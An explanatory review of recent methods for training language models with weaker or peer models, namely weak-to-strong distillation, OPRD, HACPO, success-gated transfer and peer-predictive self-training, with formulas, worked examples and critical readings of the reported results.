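Reinforcement learning costs far less on a small model than on a large one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, try to train the small model and transfer the result to the large one. Their method, W2S-OPD, still distils on the student's own answers, but it builds a new teacher for the purpose:

π_proxy = softmax(z_base + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

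Here z_base is the logits of the student before training, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of a better and a worse small model, and α sets how much of their difference to add. Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The student trains to match π_proxy under the reverse KL loss. The three models that make up this "proxy teacher" stay frozen.

An example with two tokens shows how the proxy can be better than every model it combines. Before reinforcement learning, the small model gives the right token a probability of 27%, with logits of 0 for the right token and 1 for the wrong one. Afterwards it gives 50%, with logits of 1 and 1. The large model already gives 73%, with logits of 2 and 1, so matching the trained small model would lower it to 50%. The proxy instead adds the difference between the two small models, which is +1 for the right token and 0 for the wrong one, to the large model's logits.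 With α = 1, this produces logits of 3 and 1 and gives the right token a probability of 88%.

Yu and colleagues tested three kinds of contrast with Qwen3-8B as the student:

- a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, minus the same model before it
- an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model minus a 0.6-billion-parameter one
- a 4-billion-parameter model that sees a correct hint, minus the same model with a wrong hint in the same format

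The third contrast is designed to cancel the style changes that any hint causes. The table gives average accuracy for the first two after 100 training steps.

| Contrast | Task | Worse small model | Better small model | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | 14.9% | 48.8% | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | Programming | 54.8% | 61.5% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
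| Size | Mathematics | 1.7% | 14.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Size | Programming | 18.8% | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.8% |

With the reinforcement learning contrast, the student scored 3 points higher than the small expert in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same experts reached 46.5% in mathematics and 58.7% in programming, so the contrast added 5.3 and 2.2 points. When Yu and colleagues trained a single student with both experts, it scored 52.1% in mathematics and 61.1% in programming.

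The small mathematics expert was weaker than the student only in size. It scored almost three times as high as the student did at the start, so most of the student's rise from 17.0% to 51.8% was catching up. The contrast by size is a stricter test because both small models score below the student. The student still gained 6.0 points in mathematics, although nearly half of that gain came from one competition, the November 2025 round of HMMT, where it rose from 9.0% to 20.1%.

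W2S-OPD replaces a poor target with a better one, the proxy, but once the student matches the proxy, the loss is zero and training stops improving it, even if the student could go further. When Park and colleagues ran W2S-OPD with their own models, the student passed its small teacher and then levelled off not far above it.

### Amplifying part of the student's own update

On-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), which Park and colleagues propose, has no target apart from the verifier's reward. The student learns by GRPO, and the small model only changes the size of one part of each update. At each token the method works as follows:

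1. The student samples answers, a verifier judges them, and GRPO computes the gradient g, the direction in which the token's logits should move to earn more reward.
2. Two frozen copies of the small model, from before and after its own reinforcement learning, compute their logits at the same point in the student's answer. The difference between them, shifted to have a mean of zero and scaled to a length of one, is the direction d.
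3. The method multiplies the part of g that lies along d by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged.

As a formula,

g̃ = g + λ · (d · g) · d

In two dimensions, let d = (1, 0), g = (3, 4) and λ = 0.5. The part of g along d is (3, 0), and adding half of it to g gives a new update of (4.5, 4). If g is (−3, 4), the new update is (−4.5, 4), which moves the student further away from what the small model learned than g alone would. In both cases the update grows along the axis set by the small model, in the direction set by the student's own reward.

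One of the student's solutions to an AIME 2025 problem shows the second case. The student was about to write the total, 2016, directly. The small model's learned change favoured the digit 5, which would have started a longer route through the intermediate sums 252 + 504 = 756 and 756 + 1260 = 2016. Both routes are correct. At that token, OPRD would strengthen an update towards the direct answer.

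### Faster learning or a higher limit

If g is zero, so is g̃, and vice versa, because multiplying one component by a positive number can't cancel an update. OPRD therefore has the same stationary points, where learning stops, as plain reinforcement learning. The student's limit depends on the verifier and its own capacity, whereas under distillation it stops when it matches its teacher. Park and colleagues therefore claim that the small model speeds up the student's progress towards its own limit, not that it raises that limit.

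The proof covers the logits for one fixed answer. A real model uses the same parameters for every token, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't carry over to that case. Suppose two tokens push a shared parameter by +1 and −1, so it doesn't move. If OPRD increases the first push to +1.5, the parameter moves. Also, even if two training runs have the same stationary points, they can take different paths and settle at different points.

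The table gives the mathematics results with the 4-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter student described earlier. The KDRL method adds the distillation loss to reinforcement learning.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.50 | 38.75 | 21.25 | 52.15 | 38.66 |
| Student before training | 25.63 | 19.58 | 12.50 | 46.22 | 25.98 |
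| GRPO | 46.63 | 36.42 | 21.96 | 52.52 | 39.38 |
| On-policy distillation | 46.92 | 38.21 | 21.42 | 51.24 | 39.44 |
| KDRL | 53.46 | 43.13 | 26.08 | 53.28 | 43.99 |
| OPRD | 66.92 | 56.04 | 31.42 | 53.26 | 51.91 |

The scores of the four trained students are averages over five checkpoints, taken every 30 updates up to the 150th, so they mix the speed of learning with the final level. A student that climbs steadily from 20% to 60% averages 40%, which is lower than the average of a student that stays at 50%, although it ends higher. OPRD's lead of 12.5 points over GRPO is therefore a lead in average score during training, not in final score. The learning curves show OPRD reaching GRPO's final score much earlier than GRPO does, and on various tasks OPRD needed 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO to reach the teacher's level.

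It is unclear whether GRPO would eventually catch up. In a separate test with a larger teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, OPRD passed 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while GRPO scored about 25% after 150 and 35% after 240. GRPO was still improving, which fits the claim that OPRD mainly saves time.

The size of the gain in mathematics also depends on the student. Qwen3-8B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Park and colleagues switched it off, but they warn that training for longer answers may bring some of that behaviour back. Yu and colleagues used the same model, also with thinking off, and point out that the smaller Qwen3 models learned from a much larger one. Part of the gain in both papers may therefore come from the model recovering an ability it already had. Park and colleagues repeated the test with base models, where they consider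 this problem less severe. OPRD averaged 24.3%, compared with 20.9% for GRPO, 22.2% for KDRL and 20.5% for the teacher.

OPRD also scored higher on other tasks. On four kinds of logic and number puzzle, it averaged 55.2%, compared with 44.4% for KDRL, the next best method. In programming, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, it averaged 40.1%, compared with 38.5% for distillation. Park and colleagues also trained one student on all four puzzles, using a separate small specialist for each. The student averaged 58.8%, compared with 44.7% for the specialists and 47.7% for reinforcement learning on the same mixture. They lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so their error estimates cover only the variation from sampling answers.

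### Why the direction matters

Park and colleagues prove that one small OPRD step improves the reward at least as much as an ordinary step. In the two-dimensional example, progress per unit of step size is g · g̃ = 29.5 for OPRD and g · g = 25 for the ordinary step. But the OPRD update is longer, at 6.02 compared with 5. Per unit of length it makes slightly less progress, 4.90 compared with 5, because the ordinary gradient is the steepest direction. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why OPRD should do better than GRPO with a larger step size.

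An experiment on the choice of direction gives a better reason. Park and colleagues replaced d, the change the teacher had learned through reinforcement learning, with the direction that distillation would have followed, and separately with one based on a worked solution by the teacher. With a poorly trained teacher, both were much less effective than d. A likely explanation is that the gradient from a handful of sampled answers is noisy, and the small model's earlier training helps to pick out the parts that affect the reward.

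The teacher needn't be good for this to work. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, a teacher that scored 29% helped its student reach about 88%. The teacher's influence faded as training continued, because the student's gradient became closer to perpendicular to d, which left less for OPRD to amplify.

Amplifying only the updates that agree with the teacher produced fast early gains, but then answers grew towards the length limit and accuracy fell. Amplifying only the updates that oppose the teacher brought accuracy close to zero. OPRD therefore amplifies the agreeing updates from the start and gradually begins to amplify the opposing ones too, over the first 30 updates in mathematics. By then the student's own successful answers are a more reliable guide.

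Like the preference pairs in delta learning, the direction d can include habits as well as skill. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, the small model's answers had become much shorter during its reinforcement learning. OPRD passed this habit on to the student, which stopped improving at 52.5%, below plain GRPO. When Park and colleagues instead measured the small model's change from its 30th update, after most of the shortening, the student reached 89.5%. On a second puzzle, a similar adjustment raised the result from 81.5% to 96.0%. Changing d alone made a large difference to the final results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the small model affects only the speed of training.

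### Where the correct answers come in

The methods differ in how much outside information they need.

| Method | For the weaker models | For the student |
|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | Two models whose order of quality is known | Prompts only |
| WMSS | An earlier checkpoint | A correct solution to every training question |
| W2S-OPD, reinforcement learning contrast | A verifier | Questions only |
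| W2S-OPD, size contrast | Two existing models | Questions only |
| W2S-OPD, hint contrast | A correct and a wrong hint for each question | Questions only |
| OPRD | A verifier | A verifier |

The training text in Chen and colleagues' WMSS experiments came from stronger models, although they present the method as a way to improve a model without a stronger teacher. For mathematics they used 111,657 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that a program had checked. For logic they used solutions by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and kept only those with the right answer. The old checkpoint helps the student learn more from these solutions but does not replace them.

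In Park and colleagues' own comparison, OPRD averaged 60.8% on AIME 2024 and two puzzles, while W2S-OPD averaged 49.2% and GRPO 45.4%. OPRD had more information than W2S-OPD because a verifier judged every answer its student wrote. W2S-OPD's student learned about correctness only through what the small model had learned, yet it outscored the student trained with GRPO.

When nobody can check the answers, only delta learning and the size contrast can be used. Both assume that the larger of two weak models is better at the task, and that the same change would improve the student. The first assumption can fail on tasks where larger models do worse, and a developer without correct answers might not notice.

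Like GRPO, OPRD learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, however good the teacher is, because there is no gradient to amplify. Park and colleagues ran into this problem with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model that rarely produced a valid answer to Knights and Knaves. OPRD, GRPO and KDRL all stayed below 20%, while plain distillation reached 40.5% because it needs no reward. Park and colleagues suggest briefly fine-tuning or distilling the student first, so that it has some successes to learn from.

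## Learning alongside different models

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce, but another model may have solved the same problem. Developers can train several models on the same questions and let each learn from the others' answers. This method is meant to improve every model, including the strongest, while distillation improves only the student. How much each model can gain depends partly on whether the models make different mistakes.

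### How much models' mistakes overlap

Suppose three models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If no two models ever err on the same question, the majority is always right. It is right only 70% of the time if all three always err on the same questions, and only 55% of the time if every error is shared by exactly two models.

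Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is misleading, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. An older measure, called error consistency, allows for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

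Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. If the observed figure is 79%, k is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, has the same form but treats two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement. It also uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. The observed agreement is the average over questions of

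Σ_o p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means that their mistakes overlap more.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard, on two broad sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and differences in question difficulty explained little of it.

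CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Two identical models score 0 if they give the right option a probability of 70% on every yes-or-no question, but 1 if they are certain of every answer and right 70% of the time. Some of the rise could therefore reflect greater confidence, although Goel and colleagues report similar trends with other measures. All the models date from before February 2025. Multiple-choice answers also can't show how much the models' worked solutions overlap.

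Similarity also makes models less reliable as judges of each other. All nine judge models in the study gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of written answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Agreement between two similar models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

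Goel and colleagues also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with their supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Much of the gain that seemed to come from making different mistakes may therefore have come from a more accurate supervisor.

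The experiment also suggests that a weak supervisor can sometimes raise a student above its strong ceiling, the score it reaches when trained on correct labels. On average, the students started at 75.1% and reached 82.5% after training on weak labels, while the ceiling was 86.3%. At least one of the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels was right on 89.2% of questions, so the supervisor alone was right on about 3% of all questions. The student answered 42.2% of these correctly.

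That is a little over one point of accuracy. Some of it may be luck, because a second training run on correct labels would probably also fix a few of the first run's errors. To reach 89.2%, the student would also need a way to select which of the two models to follow on each question.

### How a learner can beat all its sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, study models that learn from several experts and outperform all of them. If R is average reward on a test, h is the trained model and f_i is expert i, transcendence means that

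R(h) > max_i R(f_i)

The definition comes from 2024 work by Edwin Zhang and colleagues on chess models that outplayed the people they had learned from. Abreu and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation.

Skill denoising works like a vote. Suppose 100 experts write about the same fact. 20 of them give the right answer, and the other 80 are spread across 40 wrong ones. A model trained on this text assigns a probability of about 20% to the right answer and about 2% to each wrong one. If it always chooses its most likely answer, it will be right even though most of the experts were wrong. It would be wrong if 30 of the experts had made the same mistake.

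Abreu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who were each right about a set share of the facts, and fine-tuned the model on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

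In skill selection, the experts specialise and write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, a model that samples answers in the same proportions scores 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5).

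For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x, and g_a(x) is the share of the text about x that expert a wrote. For the model to beat both experts, the better expert on a subject must tend to write more about it. That isn't sufficient, because half of the quantity above is the model's lead over the average of the two experts, and the better expert may still be ahead of the model.

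In their test of selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to their own. The model reached high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small part of the network, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly stayed within their areas.

Skill generalisation means answering questions that no single expert could. One expert might know where a fictional scientist was born, and another might know which river runs through that town. A model that has learned both facts and can combine them could name the river in the scientist's birthplace. This resembles combining known skills in reinforcement learning, except that the parts come from different sources.

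In these experiments the learner is a separate model, so it gains by outperforming experts that never change. When the learner is the strongest member of a group, learning from the others can make it worse. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions their majority is right only 79% of the time, so training the strongest model on the majority's answers would reduce its accuracy. Avoiding this requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

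### Supplying a missing success

A verifier that checks answers against a known solution removes the need for a vote, since one correct answer is enough. Suppose a learner almost never solves a particular problem. A peer that solves it 5% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 16 attempts with probability

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

or 56%. The peer can be weaker overall, as long as it sometimes succeeds on problems that defeat the learner.

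If the learner adds the peer's 16 answers to its own and only one of the 32 is right, that answer has a GRPO advantage of about +5.6 and each wrong one has about −0.2. The group now provides a training signal where the learner's own attempts provided none. But GRPO assumes that the learner wrote the answers it trains on. The peer's solution may use words and steps to which the learner assigns very low probability, and a large update towards it can disturb the learner's other behaviour. Including a stronger model's answers also makes the group's average reward an unsuitable baseline for a weaker model.

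### How HACPO shares answers

In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed an algorithm, HACPO, to deal with these problems. It is meant for developers who maintain several models for the same work, such as a small, fast one and a larger, more accurate one. The models share checked answers during training but work alone afterwards. They may be versions of one model at different stages of training, different sizes from one family, or members of different families.

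For each batch of questions, the method works as follows:

1. Each of the n models answers every question G times (eight in the experiments), and a program marks all the answers.
2. The method calculates a separate baseline for each model k. It scales every reward by the ratio of model k's average reward in the batch, P_k, to that of the model that wrote the answer, P_j:

   μ_k = (1/(nG)) · Σ_j Σ_i (P_k / P_j) · R(y_i^j)

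Here y_i^j is the i-th answer by model j, and R is its reward. An answer's advantage for model k is its reward minus μ_k, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards for that question. When model k learns from an answer by model j, the method multiplies the advantage by P_j/P_k. It also calculates an importance weight, which compares how likely the answer is under the learner and under the model that wrote it, and excludes borrowed answers whose weight falls outside a set range.

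Suppose a strong model averages 0.8 over the batch and a weak one averages 0.4. On one question, the strong model gets six of eight answers right and the weak one gets two. The average reward over all 16 answers is 0.5. HACPO gives the strong model a higher baseline of (6 + 2 × 2)/16 = 0.625 and the weak model a lower one of (2 + 0.5 × 6)/16 = 0.3125. The standard deviation is 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.75 for the strong model and 1.375 for the weak one. The third step then doubles the effect of the strong model's answers on the weak model and halves the effect of the weak model's answers on the strong one.

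Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the true ability ratios, each model's baseline equals its own expected reward on average over all questions, but the baseline can still be wrong on a particular question. If the strong model in the example gets eight of eight right and the weak one gets seven of eight, the strong model's baseline is (8 + 2 × 7)/16 = 1.375. This exceeds the highest possible reward, so even the strong model's right answers have a negative advantage. The effect is smaller when the two models are closer in ability.

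The importance weight for a borrowed answer y is

s = π_k(y)^(1/L_k) / π_j(y)^(1/L_j)

where π_k(y) and π_j(y) are the probabilities that the learner and the author give to the answer, and L_k and L_j are its lengths in each model's tokens. If the models divide text into tokens differently, the method converts the answer back to text and divides it again for the learner. Taking these roots gives a typical probability per token. If that figure is 0.72 for the learner and 0.80 for the author, s is 0.9. The method also multiplies weights below 1 by s^α, which reduces the influence of unfamiliar answers further. With α = 1, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and with α = 3 it becomes 0.66.

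If s is 0.9 over a 700-token answer, the learner was about 10^32 times less likely than the author to write the whole answer. A weight based on that ratio would give the answer almost no influence. Because HACPO averages per token, it can teach a model solutions that the model would practically never sample, as long as no large part of the text is too surprising.

With clipping, borrowed answers usually count only if s lies between 0.8 and 1, and the lower limit rises slightly with each update on the same batch. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a 4-billion-parameter one, the average weight for borrowed answers at each step ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. Without clipping, training became unstable.

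### What HACPO achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained each combination of models for one pass through 7,500 problems from MATH. They compared HACPO with GRPO and GSPO, in which each model learns alone. HACPO builds on GSPO. The strictest control, GSPO with double rollouts, trained each model on 16 of its own answers per question, with as many updates as HACPO. It required generating twice as many answers in total as HACPO because the models didn't share them. Another comparison, naive sharing, had the models exchange answers without HACPO's adjustments.

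The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two pairs of models.

| Model | Partner | Before | GRPO alone | GSPO alone, double rollouts | Naive sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.5% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 58.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 78.9% | 78.5% | 79.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
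| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 41.2% | 57.9% | 57.5% | 52.6% | 60.1% |

The stronger partner gained in both pairs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct finished 1.9 points above the double-rollout control, and Qwen3-4B-Base finished 2.6 points above it. With naive sharing, every model scored lower than it did when trained alone, and both models in the first pair fell below their starting scores. Access to a different model's answers was therefore harmful unless the method controlled how each learner used them.

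The double-rollout control is weaker than it sounds. Doubling the rollouts raised GSPO's average for Qwen3-4B only from 68.4% to 69.1%, while ordinary GRPO reached 71.7% with half as many rollouts. HACPO beat double-rollout GSPO by 6.4 points and ordinary GRPO by 3.8. Zhang and colleagues didn't run GRPO with double rollouts.

The reported average gain over the control is 3.6 points for six models in three pairs. That figure uses an average score of 39.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, but the model's seven published scores average 37.2%. Correcting this lowers the overall gain to about 3.3 points.

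Small tests also strongly affect the averages. AMC23 has 40 questions and AIME 2025 has 30, but each counts as much as the full MATH test. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered two more AMC23 questions correctly under HACPO than under the control, which accounts for 0.7 points of its 1.9-point average gain. On the full MATH test, its accuracy rose only from 93.9% to 94.3%. MATH also counts twice, because MATH-500 is a subset of it.

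The best evidence that the gains are not due to chance comes from repeated runs of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter base models with five random seeds. On MATH-500, HACPO averaged 68.1% for the smaller model and 79.9% for the larger, compared with 65.2% and 77.0% for the control, and it was ahead with every seed. These runs cover only one pair of models and one test, whose problems resemble the training problems. All the training used mathematics, and the results measure accuracy but not coverage.

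### Whether the partner's knowledge matters

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence that a stronger model could learn from a weaker one. On 627 of 7,424 problems (8.4%), the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate than the 4-billion-parameter one. Some of these cases must be luck, since each model had only eight attempts per problem. With that few attempts, a model that solves a problem half the time will outscore one that solves it 60% of the time in about a quarter of comparisons. Only the smaller model solved some of the problems, and those are where the larger one needs help, but the researchers don't say how many there were.

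The choice of partner made little difference. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.1% alongside the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 59.7% alongside Llama-3.2-3B and 60.3% alongside an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 49.3% alongside the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 49.6% alongside Llama-3.2-1B, which had scored only about 18% before training. It reached 48.7% alongside both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

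If the gains came mainly from knowledge that only the partner had, a much better partner should have helped more. Some of the benefit may instead come from practising on answers that are slightly unfamiliar to the learner, whichever model wrote them. Training two copies of the same model to share answers under HACPO could test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run.

Other experiments show that the partner should keep learning too. When the researchers froze the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and trained only the smaller one with HACPO, the smaller one scored 45.2%, slightly less than when it trained alone with GRPO. With on-policy distillation from the same frozen model, it scored 40.6%, close to the teacher's own 41.2%.

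A fairer form of distillation first trained the larger model with double rollouts and then used it as the teacher. The smaller model reached 46.0%, still 3.3 points below its score with HACPO, and the whole process took 6 hours 26 minutes, compared with 5 hours 31 minutes for HACPO. HACPO therefore looks useful for a developer who wants both models, but anyone who needs only one would have to decide whether the gain is worth training a second.

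The adjustment for ability helped the smaller, weaker model more. Replacing HACPO's baseline with the usual group average lowered the smaller model's score from 49.3% to 46.5% and the larger model's from 60.1% to 58.6%. Removing the extra scaling of answers borrowed from the other model lowered the smaller model's score to 46.2% but left the larger model's almost unchanged, at 60.0%.

### Sharing answers, scores or rescues

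Models can share less than their full set of answers. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, compare three methods built on GRPO, in which each model gives five answers per question:

- Peer rollout pooling adds the other models' answers to the learner's own group.
- XGRPO trains each model only on its own answers, but adjusts their advantages using the rewards that the other models earned.
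- Success-gated transfer (SGT) borrows an answer only when all of the learner's attempts fail and another model has succeeded.

Pooling requires comparing the learner's probabilities with the author's, even when the two models divide the same text into different tokens. Liu and colleagues add up the author's log-probabilities within each word and spread the total evenly over the learner's tokens. If the author divides a word into three tokens with log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.2 and −0.5, and the learner divides it into two, each of the learner's tokens gets −0.6. Without this correction, the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH was 58% instead of 69%.

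XGRPO avoids the problem because it shares only numbers. This can make learning steadier, but it can't show the learner what a solution looks like. If the learner fails every attempt and a peer succeeds, XGRPO can only mark the learner's failures as worse than average.

SGT adds a term to the usual loss:

L = L_GRPO − λ · log π(y* | x)

Here y* is a peer's correct answer to question x, and λ is 0.1. The extra term applies only when the learner needs a peer's help. A peer that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Over 15 passes through the data, as in the main experiment, that chance rises to 98%. Unlike HACPO, SGT has no importance weight that excludes unfamiliar answers, so it can push the learner towards a solution however unlikely the learner is to produce it.

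Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the weaker Qwen3-1.7B-Base together on MATH. SGT gave the best average result. It raised the stronger model's accuracy by 17.9 points and the weaker model's by 25.3, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 for GRPO alone. XGRPO usually matched GRPO or did slightly better. Pooling held back the weaker model and lowered the average.

The stronger model therefore gains only one point over GRPO, based on a single run of each method. In HACPO's repeated runs on MATH-500, the standard deviation of a method's scores across seeds was 0.3 to 0.9 points, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The weaker model's 3.8-point gain is more convincing.

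The comparison gives every model the same training schedule and number of rollouts, with or without sharing. That is fair for someone training both models anyway, and SGT itself adds very little computation. But someone who wants only the stronger model could use the weaker model's computation for extra rollouts instead, and the main comparison doesn't test this.

Liu and colleagues also tried sharing answers after training instead of during it. They trained both models separately with GRPO and then fine-tuned each on the other's correct answers. Accuracy ended 8.1 and 6.9 points lower than with GRPO alone. They conclude that a peer's answers work better as an occasional supplement to the learner's own practice. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the later fine-tuning covered all the questions the peer had solved and ran without reinforcement learning.

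SGT seemed much more effective in a wider test that combined mathematics with science and common-sense questions. When Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B trained together, SGT scored 10 to 30 points higher than GRPO on several datasets. A pair of Qwen and Phi models gained only 2 to 3 points on two of the datasets where SGT helped them.

The Llama pair's gains may come as much from learning the answer format as from better reasoning. The marking program counts a correct answer as wrong if the model doesn't put it inside a particular box command, and several models started with low scores under this rule. The test lasted only 50 training steps. A model that never uses the box fails every attempt, so SGT shows it a properly formatted answer from its peer. Both methods had the same instructions and marking, but SGT could still have taught the format sooner.

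### Learning from peers without an answer key

Unlike the sharing methods above, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on a verifier. In its method, PST, several models answer a question one at a time in random order, each after reading all the earlier attempts. The last model's answer serves as the group's conclusion because that model has read every other attempt.

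For each earlier answer y_i, the method measures how much it helps its own author to predict the final answer y_N:

r_i = log p_i(y_N | x, y_i) − log p_i(y_N | x)

A high score means that the model's answer made the group's conclusion more likely. The method then trains each of these models on its own answer with weight

α_i = 1 / (1 + e^(r_i/τ))

where τ is 3. An answer with a score of 6 gets a weight of 0.12, one with a score of 0 gets 0.5, and one with a score of −3 gets 0.73. The last model trains on the final answer at full weight, and the order changes before each of the five passes through the questions.

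Feng and colleagues say that the weights apply a stronger correction to answers that disagree with the group. But the published loss makes each model more likely to repeat its own answer, so a larger weight reinforces a disagreeing answer. A more plausible source of improvement is the last position, where a model can compare several attempts and then learns from the answer it writes.

PST raised average accuracy across Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B by 3.0 points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on MATH problems with whole-number answers and 4.3 on multi-step arithmetic. In a separate test with two Llama models, the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models both improved, so the stronger model gained without a better teacher or an answer key.

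Feng and colleagues also had each model choose the best of several answers written by each of the others. They measured how much this choice improved accuracy, as Song and colleagues did in their work on self-training. In most cases, the best judge was a different model from the one that had written the answers. But two of the three possible judges were not the author, so chance alone would produce this result two thirds of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that models judge other models' answers better than their own. After training, the gain from the best judge shrank by 26% to 40%.

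A mathematical model of the process predicts that all the participants catch up with the group's judgement:

ds_i/dt = a · (1 − s_i) · max(v − s_i, 0)

dv/dt = b · (1 − v) · max_i s_i

Here s_i is the ability of model i, v is the quality of the group's judgement, and a and b are positive constants. The second equation makes v rise towards 1 whenever any model has some ability, so the equations predict that every group eventually becomes perfect. This prediction follows from the assumption that better answers always lead to better judgement. In the experiments, however, the gains levelled off within five passes.

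The controls leave it unclear how PST compares with training alone. Feng and colleagues gave fine-tuning and GRPO the same number of updates as PST and found smaller, less consistent gains. But PST had an advantage because it practised on the test questions themselves, without their answers, while the other methods trained on 500 problems from another dataset. The researchers also report that ordinary self-training and majority-vote training don't account for PST's improvement, but they leave tests on unseen questions for future work.
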